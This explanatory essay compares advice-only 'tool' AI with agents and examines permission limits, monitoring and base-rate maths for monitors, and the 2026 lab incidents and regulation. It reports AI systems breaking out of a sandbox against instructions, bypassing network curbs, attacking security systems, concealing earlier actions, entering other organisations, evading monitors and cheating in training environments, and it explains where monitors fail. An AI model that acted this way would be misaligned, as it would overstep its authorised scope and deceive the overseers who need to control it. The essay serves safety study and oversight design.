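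AI may eventually make such proofs easier to find. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested how well leading language models could predict whether programs from a software verification competition would finish. Their predictions were nearly as accurate as those of specialised tools, but they were much worse at producing valid proofs, and they did worse on longer programs. Proofs matter if the AI might be untrustworthy, because people can check its proofs but would have to trust its predictions.

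Engineers can also leave the model unverified and prove something about the much smaller program that carries out its requests. For example, they might prove that this program will never open the payroll file, whatever the model requests. Such a proof wouldn't show whether the model's advice was safe to follow.

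## Building systems that answer instead of acting

Some researchers propose building AI that only gives advice. Suppose a hospital asks a superintelligent system how to reduce infections. An agent with enough access could rewrite the cleaning rota, order new taps and change prescriptions overnight. A system that only answered questions would leave those changes to the staff, who could refuse to make them. Researchers have proposed several such systems, which differ in how closely they resemble an agent.

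### What each design removes

An oracle lacks only the ability to act, so it may still have goals. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) finds that even such a limited system is hard to control. The hospital's oracle might reply that bacteria are growing in the taps on ward 6. The staff would decide whether to replace the taps, but they would depend on the oracle to mention any other cause and any drawback of the new taps.

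*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky complained that its researchers imagined an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, which he thought was a poor picture of how software normally works. He proposed a "tool" instead, modeled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. Agents and tools both calculate which action would best achieve some target, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays it. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no overall aim, and so no reason to trick anyone.

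For the hospital, a tool might list ten measures with their costs and expected effects. Managers could change the criteria and run it again. The tool's scoring would still influence their decision, because they would probably never read about the measure it ranked 200th.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines many AI services instead of a single general system. Each service would do a bounded task, and together they could do almost anything, including develop new services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* says Drexler is asking what would happen if future AI looked a lot like current AI, but better. For example, a translation service could surpass every human translator without having any plans for the world.

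The hospital might use separate services to analyse swabs, search medical journals, design rotas and check the other services' work. Managers would decide how to combine the results. But some services might act on their own, because Drexler includes agents as one class of product among many. He says that the conditions for keeping a collection of services from behaving like an agent need further study.

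In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) try to design a learning process that leaves an AI without goals. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and "goal-directedness", which means preferring some outcomes to others. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be very intelligent but have very few ways to act and no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true.

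The hospital might ask the system for the probability that infections on ward 6 will fall by a fifth within six months if staff replace the taps. The system might answer 0.7. Managers would choose which measures to ask about and how high the probability must be to justify the expense.

Bengio and colleagues want each question put to Scientist AI, their proposed system, to have exactly one correct output, so that the system can't choose an answer for its effect on people. They acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate that output. A probability rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values and carries less than seven bits, which leaves very little room for a hidden message. But Scientist AI would also provide explanations, which could carry as much information as any other text. The paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working system. In the short term,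 the researchers would adapt an existing model, which they expect to offer weaker assurances than a system trained from scratch.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would allow a wider range of systems than these designs. He thinks the most acute risks come from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants developers to avoid putting all three in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A very capable model that only answers questions is general and intelligent but passive. A personal assistant might be general and autonomous but not very capable.

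Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of other systems would face more ordinary rules. In his hospital example, a system with all three properties could analyse all incoming patient data, design treatments, manage clinical trials and schedule staff for several hospitals at once. A developer could avoid strict liability by selling a narrow agent that only adjusts ventilation, or a general adviser that leaves every action to people. The hospital might then recreate the combination by connecting the adviser to many narrow agents.

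### Answers that steer people

Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but it has a large effect on traffic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern points out that many drivers follow its directions, and that sending each driver along the route that looks fastest can make traffic worse for everyone. He also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Neither effect requires the tool to have a goal or anyone to intend the result.

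A system that chose its words to get a particular reaction would be more worrying, especially since AI has already raised more in donations than professional canvassers. Drexler answers that developers can ask a system to maximise the quality of its advice without asking it to maximise the chance that people accept it.

Suppose plan A would cut infections by 30% if staff followed it, but there is only a 40% chance that they will. Plan B would cut infections by 20%, and there is a 90% chance that they will follow it. A system that ranks plans by their effect if followed puts A first. A system that ranks them by the expected fall in infections puts B first, since B's expected reduction is 18% and A's is 12%. The second ranking looks more sensible here, but it can reward deception. If hiding A's side effects would raise the chance that staff follow it to 95%, A's expected reduction becomes 28.5%,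 and the system does best by its own measure when it hides them.

Ranking plans by what they would do if followed removes this incentive from the choice of plan, but it doesn't settle how the system should describe the plan. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argues that explaining a plan is itself a hard problem. Deep Blue could recommend a chess move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Someone has to define a good summary, and the obvious definitions have flaws. If a good summary is one that leaves people with accurate beliefs, the system might choose predictions that come true because people believe them. A report that the hospital's outbreak was unstoppable might lead managers to close the building, after which it would have no infections.

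Bengio and colleagues address such self-fulfilling predictions by having Scientist AI answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Its forecast for the hospital would then leave out any panic that the forecast might cause. This improves on Karnofsky's tool, provided that the system has learned to answer this hypothetical question rather than predict what will actually happen.

Drexler accepts that competition could undo such precautions, because it may favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. For example, a hospital can tell today which of two advisers sounds more convincing, but it may need a year to find out which gave better advice.

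### Whether answering a hard question requires planning

Karnofsky tentatively thought that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them, and that carrying one out is a separate step that programmers could leave out. Yudkowsky replied that no program could list all the actions relevant to a hard problem, so a great deal of intelligence must go into deciding where to look.

He gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on this would have to do original research in computer science and write its own programs, so it would be planning its own work even if it only displayed a list of moves.

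This shows that a powerful tool would have to plan, but not that its plans would extend beyond the problem. A chess program searches through millions of positions, but its search doesn't include ways to get another computer. Yudkowsky's argument is more troubling for a system with information about the outside world, because one way to answer a hard question is to get more data or computing power. Karnofsky replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more data would help, explain what to collect and why. The hospital's tool, for example, would recommend testing the water tanks and take no further action.

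Karnofsky was describing a program that programmers write in separable steps. Developers train today's models instead of writing them that way, and can't simply delete the part that pursues goals. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's site, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more "driven" and more like an agent. Gwern says he considered the risk of a tool's internal planning mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

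Bengio and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis. They say that a model trained only to predict human writing isn't goal-directed, but that developers usually make it so with further training. They therefore want a different training method, not just a different last step. The dispute is about whether a model can become superhuman at hard questions without training that rewards it for reaching goals. The success of text prediction is some evidence that it can, but much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards results.

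### How a tool becomes an agent

The same model can answer or act depending on the software around it, so the restriction to answering is easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Even if each answer were an honest prediction, the combined system would pursue the goal.

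A tool might itself recommend being allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that stays within its owner's resources. One of those resources is the AI, which may be better at the job than anyone else available. The hospital's tool might correctly advise managers to let it run the ventilation and pharmacy systems directly. A commenter on Karnofsky's proposal described a darker case in which a user asks a tool to plan for peace on earth, and it offers to begin when the user presses Enter. Two years later the only sound is crickets, which implies that no people are left.

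In both cases the restriction fails only if people agree to give it up. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail to help them keep it. A copy of Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an answer would cause harm, and withhold the answer if that probability exceeded a threshold. The same guardrail could check the actions of other companies' agents.

The guardrail's risk threshold has to be very low if the system acts often. Suppose the guardrail permits any action with less than a 1% chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each have a 0.5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is over 99%. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the system it checks. It offers no protection against someone who runs a copy of the model without it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical measures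 will not be enough without laws and treaties.

### Gwern's case that agents will outcompete tools

Gwern thinks that tools would lose out to agents even if they worked as intended. His economic argument is that waiting for a person to approve each action limits how fast a process can run. If approval takes half the time, the process can never run more than twice as fast, however quick the AI becomes. In general, if approval takes a share h of the time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. High-frequency trading firms can't have many people approving trades, and when the software of one such firm, Knight Capital, went wrong, losses mounted before staff could intervene.

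Karnofsky had claimed that most software works as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that people notice only the programs that ask for their input. A computer moves data around in memory without its owner's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's. These examples suggest that software asks for approval only as long as human judgement adds enough to justify the delay.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at thinking, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose one of the hospital's 1,000 rooms is the source of an outbreak. A system that reads swab results from single rooms in random order will need about 500 results on average to find it. An agent can have staff pool the swabs from half the rooms, test the mixture for the bacterium, and then do the same with the half that must contain the source. It needs only ten tests, because halving 1,000 ten times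 leaves a single room.

He adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so it will match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. This assumes, as he notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also considers only how well the system achieves its goal, and leaves out what else an agent might do, which is the worry that leads people to choose tools.

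The learning argument has a weakness too. A tool could ask the hospital to pool the swabs, and would then find the room in the same ten tests, but it would take longer than an agent because each test needs approval. If each test takes two days and approval takes an hour, ten rounds take 490 hours instead of 480, which is about 2% longer. If the task is to find a fault in the hospital's software, where a test takes one second and approval takes a minute, ten rounds take 610 seconds instead of 10, so the agent is 61 times as fast.

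Many of the actions on Gwern's list also take place inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to work on a question and which examples to train on. A developer could allow all of these and still prevent the system from acting in the outside world, for example by sending email or spending money. Such a system would be more of an agent than Google Maps, but it would still get many of the benefits Gwern describes. His argument is therefore much stronger for fast work on other people's computers than for slow research.

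### Whether developers would accept the restriction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that developers won't keep AI confined, because a company that constrained its AI too tightly would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor. They add that smaller groups connect each new model to every tool they can find, and that there are already far too many interactions for people to monitor.

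Developers have been keen to build agents. Aguirre notes that major AI companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent", and *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that companies build agents because users want them. Anthropic's staff now routinely give Claude access that the company would have refused a year earlier.

Competition also seems to be why Anthropic changed its safety policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The pledge did not require Anthropic to build tools instead of agents, but a company known for its caution that won't promise to pause alone is also unlikely to promise to give up its most popular kind of product.

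Even an agreement among the leading companies would not cover open models, which anyone can download and run. These typically trail the best closed models by a few months. If the leading companies restricted their models to answering questions, other people could soon build unrestricted agents from open models of similar ability. Those people would still need computers to run the agents, and the delay would give defenders some time to prepare.

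However, developers accepted several restrictions in 2026 that delayed their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that it suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

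One of these measures came close to turning agents back into tools. After an agent in training got past a network restriction on September 20, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported the statement in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Under that wording, the models could still have answered questions. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

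"They won't" is therefore too strong if it means that developers will never give up speed or sales for safety, but it is more plausible as a prediction about lasting restrictions. The 2026 measures were temporary or applied to particular models, and several followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies. None committed a developer to building systems that only answer.

Restrictions that bind every competitor would be easier to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed. Under Aguirre's liability rule, a developer that combined autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for harm that others now bear. Aguirre also wants international limits on computing power, starting with separate decisions by the United States and China not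 to build superintelligence. Karnofsky likewise thought the answer to a reckless race was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

Some users may need little forcing to keep making decisions themselves. Drexler expects competition to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A hospital board that meets once a month loses almost no time by reading an AI's report before it votes. The pressure to remove people is greatest in fast digital work, where waiting for their approval takes up most of the time. That is also where a system could most quickly obtain money, computers and passwords.

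## Limiting permissions and monitoring systems in use

Companies can limit what an AI system is allowed to do and monitor what it does. Banks and accountants have long applied the same measures to people, since even a trusted employee may make a mistake or steal. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that supervising an AI agent is not very different from supervising a person, so many of the same techniques should work, and some should work better than they do on people.

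Suppose the furniture wholesaler described earlier has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads about 400 invoices a month, matches each with an order and sends the money. A fraudster might send it a false invoice, or a forged letter saying that a real supplier has changed banks. The agent might pay a bill twice. It might also try to move money for its own purposes, the most important case if the agent is a superintelligence.

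### Six limits on an agent that pays invoices

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its current task needs. Separation of duties divides a job so that nobody can complete it alone. An approval step holds an action until an independent person or device authorises it. The wholesaler could combine these with spending limits, credentials that expire, and logs of the agent's actions.

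| Measure | How the wholesaler applies it | Failure it stops | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can pay suppliers on a list, but cannot open the payroll or edit the list | Paying a stranger's false invoice | Overpaying a real supplier |
| Separation of duties | A bookkeeper maintains the supplier list | The agent inventing a supplier and paying it | A forged letter that fools the bookkeeper |
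| Approval step | A manager approves payments above $5,000 | One very large wrong payment | Many smaller ones |
| Spending and rate limits | The bank allows $20,000 and 30 payments a day | Emptying the account overnight | A slow loss that stays under the limit |
| Expiring credentials | The agent's key to the bank account works for one hour | A thief using the key next week | Misuse within the hour |
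| Logs | The bank records every payment | None directly, though they show where money went | Everything, if nobody reads them |

The spending limit and the logs depend on each other. If the bank allows D dollars a day, and t working days pass before somebody notices that money is missing, the wholesaler can lose at most

D × t

If the firm sets a daily limit of $20,000 and checks the accounts every 20 working days, it can lose at most $400,000 between checks. Checking every five days reduces that to $100,000. The firm could also lower the daily limit, but not below what it has to pay on its busiest day.

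Approval steps take people's time. If the manager spent three minutes on each of the 400 invoices, the work would take 20 hours a month. Reviewing only invoices above $5,000 would take two hours if they made up a tenth of the total. People who have to approve too much stop reading what they approve. The Understanding AI article describes how this happened to its writer when he tried Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that runs commands on the user's computer. He often did not understand what he was approving, became annoyed by the constant requests, and gave the agent blanket permission for many common commands.

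An approval also protects little if the approver knows only what the agent reports. A manager who sees only the agent's summary, "monthly timber delivery, as agreed", would approve a false payment as readily as a real one. The wholesaler could show the manager the original invoice, the order and the account number from the bookkeeper's list. The manager would have more to check, but would no longer rely on evidence written by the agent making the request.

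### Putting the limits out of the agent's reach

The wholesaler could instruct the agent never to pay more than $5,000 without asking. SC Media's columnist warns that a policy an agent is expected to follow is different from a control that prevents it from acting. The columnist recommends checking every request outside the model before any software carries it out.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's own research. OpenAI told a model working on a public benchmark to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, which had made earlier models give up, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and published the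 results.

A limit is harder to remove when somebody else enforces it. The wholesaler's bank applies the daily limit on its own computers, so even an agent with administrator rights over every machine in the firm would have to break into the bank or persuade its staff. The bank also keeps its own records, which the agent can't delete from the wholesaler's office. A superintelligence might get past the bank, but the bank has been defending itself against thieves for much longer than the wholesaler has.

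Separation of duties is weaker when the same model does both jobs. If one copy maintains the supplier list and another pays the invoices, a forged letter that fools one may well fool the other. The copies might also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It would be better to give one of the jobs to a person or a different kind of program, though a clever enough agent might still persuade the person.

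Luuk's simulations suggested that approval steps shrink a more intelligent agent's lead, but only among agents that could not bypass them. In practice, the benefit depends on how hard the wholesaler and its bank make it to bypass the steps.

### Apollo Research's framework

The wholesaler's limits are specific to one job. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, offer a more general way to decide what an AI system should have in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They point out that researchers don't agree on which abilities would allow a system to escape human control, how those abilities combine, or how strong they would have to be. Their framework therefore concentrates on three things outside the model that people can change now.

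A system's deployment context is its intended use and the place where people use it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is in the same environment as one that helps to select targets, but a failure would have very different consequences. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and complexity and lack of time to respond would help the damage spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

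Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the software for sending email. Permissions determine what it may do with them. A system might be able to read posts on a social media site without having permission to publish any, or have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. Affordances and permissions are both part of what earlier sections called access.

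For the wholesaler, the connection to the bank is an affordance, and the right to pay listed suppliers is a permission. Stix and colleagues would have the firm ask whether the agent needs the connection, since the agent could prepare the payments for a person to send. If it does, the firm should consider every action the connection makes possible, then restrict the permissions to what the job requires. They also recommend planning for a future system that manipulates poorly informed users into granting it more permissions.

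Affordances and permissions are harder to tell apart when a permission is only an instruction. In OpenAI's benchmark example, the model had no permission to publish on GitHub but found a way to do it. Anyone applying the framework therefore has to know which permissions the surrounding software enforces and which depend on the model following instructions.

In the longer term, Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to have reasons to loosen restrictions, because restrictions make a system less useful. More advanced systems may also persuade people to grant them access, or get around the restrictions in ways nobody foresees. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough access to cause a disaster, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment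 would not remove the danger completely.

This forecast is more speculative than the advice. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities for particular disasters, and only 12 of the 40 scenarios they found in the literature were concrete enough to place on a graph of severity and persistence. The framework also can't show whether a superintelligence could gain access that people withheld. It is most clearly useful for systems that can't yet reliably gain such access, and for the many accidents in which a system uses a permission it should never have had. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator once bought an item when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

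### What monitors watch and when

The agent can still misuse permissions that the job requires, and monitoring is meant to detect this. A monitor can check the agent's actions, such as each payment it requests, and its outputs, such as its emails to suppliers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this too. Some monitors examine the numerical activity inside the model.

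Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. If the wholesaler's agent wrote that it would split a large payment to avoid the manager, a monitor could stop it before any money moved. But the reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the agent will do. Developers could make it unreliable by rewarding models for reasoning that looks harmless, because the models may learn to leave out the harmful parts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company tries hard to avoid such training but discovered that it had accidentally done it in a fraction of its training runs.

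Monitors range from simple rules to people. A rule might flag any payment more than twice as large as the supplier's last one. Another AI model can judge less obvious cases, and a person can call the supplier. Each is slower and more expensive than the one before, so developers usually use the cheaper monitors to select what the more expensive ones examine.

Timing matters as much as accuracy. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* emphasises that agents cause incidents directly through their actions, so people need to notice failures as they happen. A monitor that reads the wholesaler's records every Friday may find a fraud that happened on Monday, but too late to prevent it. A monitor that checks each payment before the bank receives it can prevent the fraud, but also delays every honest payment.

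A monitor that blocks actions can also interrupt harmless tasks. Suppose it blocks one in every 1,000 harmless actions, and an agent needs 1,000 such actions to finish a task. If the errors are independent, the monitor has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of interrupting the task at least once. Developers can avoid this by blocking only the most dangerous actions immediately and reviewing the rest later, but some harm will then happen before anyone responds.

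### The base-rate problem

Large developers have to find a few harmful actions among an enormous number of harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alerts

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

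Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 834 hours, or a full working day for 104 people. Because reviewers will find so few real alerts, they may be tempted to dismiss them without looking closely.

In general, if a share p of all actions are harmful, d is the share of those that the monitor detects, and f is its rate of false alarms on harmless actions, the chance that an alert is real is

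p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

In this example p is one in a million. Raising d from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference to the result, because false alarms cause nearly all the alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to reduce false alarms to about one in a million harmless actions, a thousandfold improvement.

A second check on the flagged actions can achieve this if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If the second check is just as accurate, it confirms 9.8 of the 9.9 real alerts and only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. That leaves about 20 alerts a day, half of them real, which one person could review in under two hours. Since the second check examines only one action in 1,000, it can cost far more per action than the first without greatly increasing the total cost.

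However, the two checks may make the same mistakes. Both might flag an unusual but legitimate action, such as a large payment to a new supplier. If the second check also flags 20% of the first monitor's false alarms, about 2,000 false alerts a day remain instead of 10, and only about one alert in 200 is real.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous when they hide harmful actions. To catch more harmful actions, the company could run both monitors on everything and investigate whenever either raises an alarm, though this roughly doubles the false alarms. If each monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and the misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000, or about one every 1,000 days. But if the second misses half of what the first misses, a harmful action gets past both about every 20 days.

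Two monitors are likely to miss the same problems if developers trained them on the same examples, or if both rely on the agent's written reasoning. A better pair might be an AI that reads the reasoning and a simple program that compares payments with the bank's records. An agent could leave its plan out of its reasoning, but the payment would still appear in the bank's records.

These calculations assume that harmful actions are like the ones in the company's tests. An agent trying to avoid detection would choose the actions the monitor is least likely to catch, so the 99% figure might not apply. AI systems have sometimes evaded or disabled their monitors.

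A longer plan gives the monitor more opportunities to catch it. If a plan takes 20 harmful actions and the monitor independently misses each one 1% of the time, the chance of missing all 20 is negligible. But if the same blind spot hides every action, the monitor misses either all of them or none, and the chance of missing the whole plan is still 1%.

### OpenAI's monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reads an agent's whole sequence of actions. Each action may look acceptable on its own while the actions together produce something nobody would have approved. For example, the wholesaler's agent might pay three $4,000 invoices for the same sofas. No single payment needs approval, but the wholesaler ends up paying for the sofas three times.

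Judging whole sequences of actions can also ease the base-rate problem. Suppose the 10 million daily actions belong to 100,000 tasks of 100 actions each, and 10 of the tasks are harmful. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless tasks produces about 100 false alerts a day instead of 10,000. This helps only if the monitor judges tasks as accurately as single actions, and waiting to see more of a task may delay the alert.

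OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and ask the user to examine it. The company tested it by replaying a small set of tasks in which its model had previously misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to enter other employees' machines without a good reason. The test is useful evidence about problems OpenAI already knew of, but weaker evidence about new ones.

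The attack on Hugging Face that month came from test runs, which OpenAI monitored less closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on major training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to all tool use by Astra.

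In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the reasoning, the actions and the whole sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

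A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted much longer. But it would be far too slow for the wholesaler, whose agent could make all 30 of its daily payments in a minute. The bank's limit would have to contain the loss until someone paused the agent. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a company with thin margins may struggle to afford the same.

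OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers when it released Astra in September. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing. When another company's software uses the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A user who mainly wants the task finished has a reason to press "continue" without much thought, as the Understanding AI writer did.

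OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could therefore have received fewer flags because it behaved better, because its written reasoning revealed less, or both.

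Another test is less open to this doubt because it counted what the models tried to do. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The tests ran in a simulation without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so they don't establish how either model would behave in other settings. OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an added layer.

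On September 1, before the release, OpenAI had concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Engineers in older industries would support such a conclusion with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The wholesaler could argue that its agent can't lose more than $100,000 before somebody notices, using the bank's limit and records of the weekly checks as evidence. A safety case for Astra would be much harder to make. OpenAI would have to explain, for instance, why the monitoring is good enough even though the model has become harder to monitor.

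### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic acknowledged in August that its hacking tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has added a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect when a model probes the environment aggressively, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It acts faster than OpenAI's hour but covers a narrower range of behaviour.

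When outside companies test Anthropic's models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic asks them to monitor the models continuously too. It recommends giving the monitor a description of what the test permits. Without it, the monitor may not be able to tell an attack on the practice target from one on a real company, because the commands can be identical.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had monitored tests less closely than other work. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A monitor that covers only half of all harmful actions, and detects 99% of those, will still miss about half. Extending coverage may therefore help more than improving accuracy. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

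The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote in a letter that the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply to an earlier inquiry suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic says its audits before release also did not reveal misalignment this severe.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. The monitors had flagged flawed training environments, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and some of those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss, though this means reviewers will spend more time on false alarms.

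### Whether containment depends on detection

In December 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, published *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026). Verma argues that the companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents. But she also argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's abilities, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see.

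This is too strong as a general rule. The wholesaler's bank will refuse the 31st payment of the day whether or not anyone is watching. But a daily limit bounds the total loss only if somebody eventually notices that something is wrong, because the loss, D × t, keeps growing for as long as t does. People also need detection to discover that a barrier has failed. Two of the organisations Claude entered would have learned this much sooner if they had noticed the intrusion.

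An AI system's resources may not grow steadily, because it could use what it gains to gain more. A thief who steals $20,000 a day is easier to deal with than one who uses the first $20,000 to hire helpers. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before people detect it. RAND also finds that developers have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

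The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, proposes a scale of warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems in use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment or measurable harm. By level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Mythos 5's attempt to make its earlier posts look harmless resembles the concealment at level 4, but it happened in a test with safeguards removed, and the scale is mostly about systems in ordinary use.

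Detection is useful only if somebody can stop the agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and checks that it can no longer reach any system. The drill has to include agents that work together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group. The wholesaler could run one by cancelling its agent's credentials and then trying to make a one-cent payment with them.

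### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this, including with fines. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control among these risks. The code defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues, who quote this definition, doubt that the code was meant to cover small lapses such as Operator's unwanted purchase.

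A developer might use permissions and monitoring to meet the duty to manage the risk, but the duty doesn't set a spending limit for the wholesaler's agent. The AI Act has more specific requirements for logs and human oversight, but they apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as some that select job applicants. An agent that pays invoices would not normally be classed as high-risk. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

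The main incidents of 2026 happened in tests, some in developers' own environments and others in those of outside evaluators. It is less clear how far the rules apply to such tests than to released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, describes how the company's practices fit the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a system getting around oversight. California's act also requires developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control. Reporting helps others learn from an incident, but a company can report only the incidents it has noticed.

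Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company's monitors ran on all the systems the company said they covered, and might have discovered that test runs received less attention. An auditor can also check who holds powerful credentials and whether they expire. But audits happen only from time to time, so they can't replace a monitor that has to stop an action within seconds.

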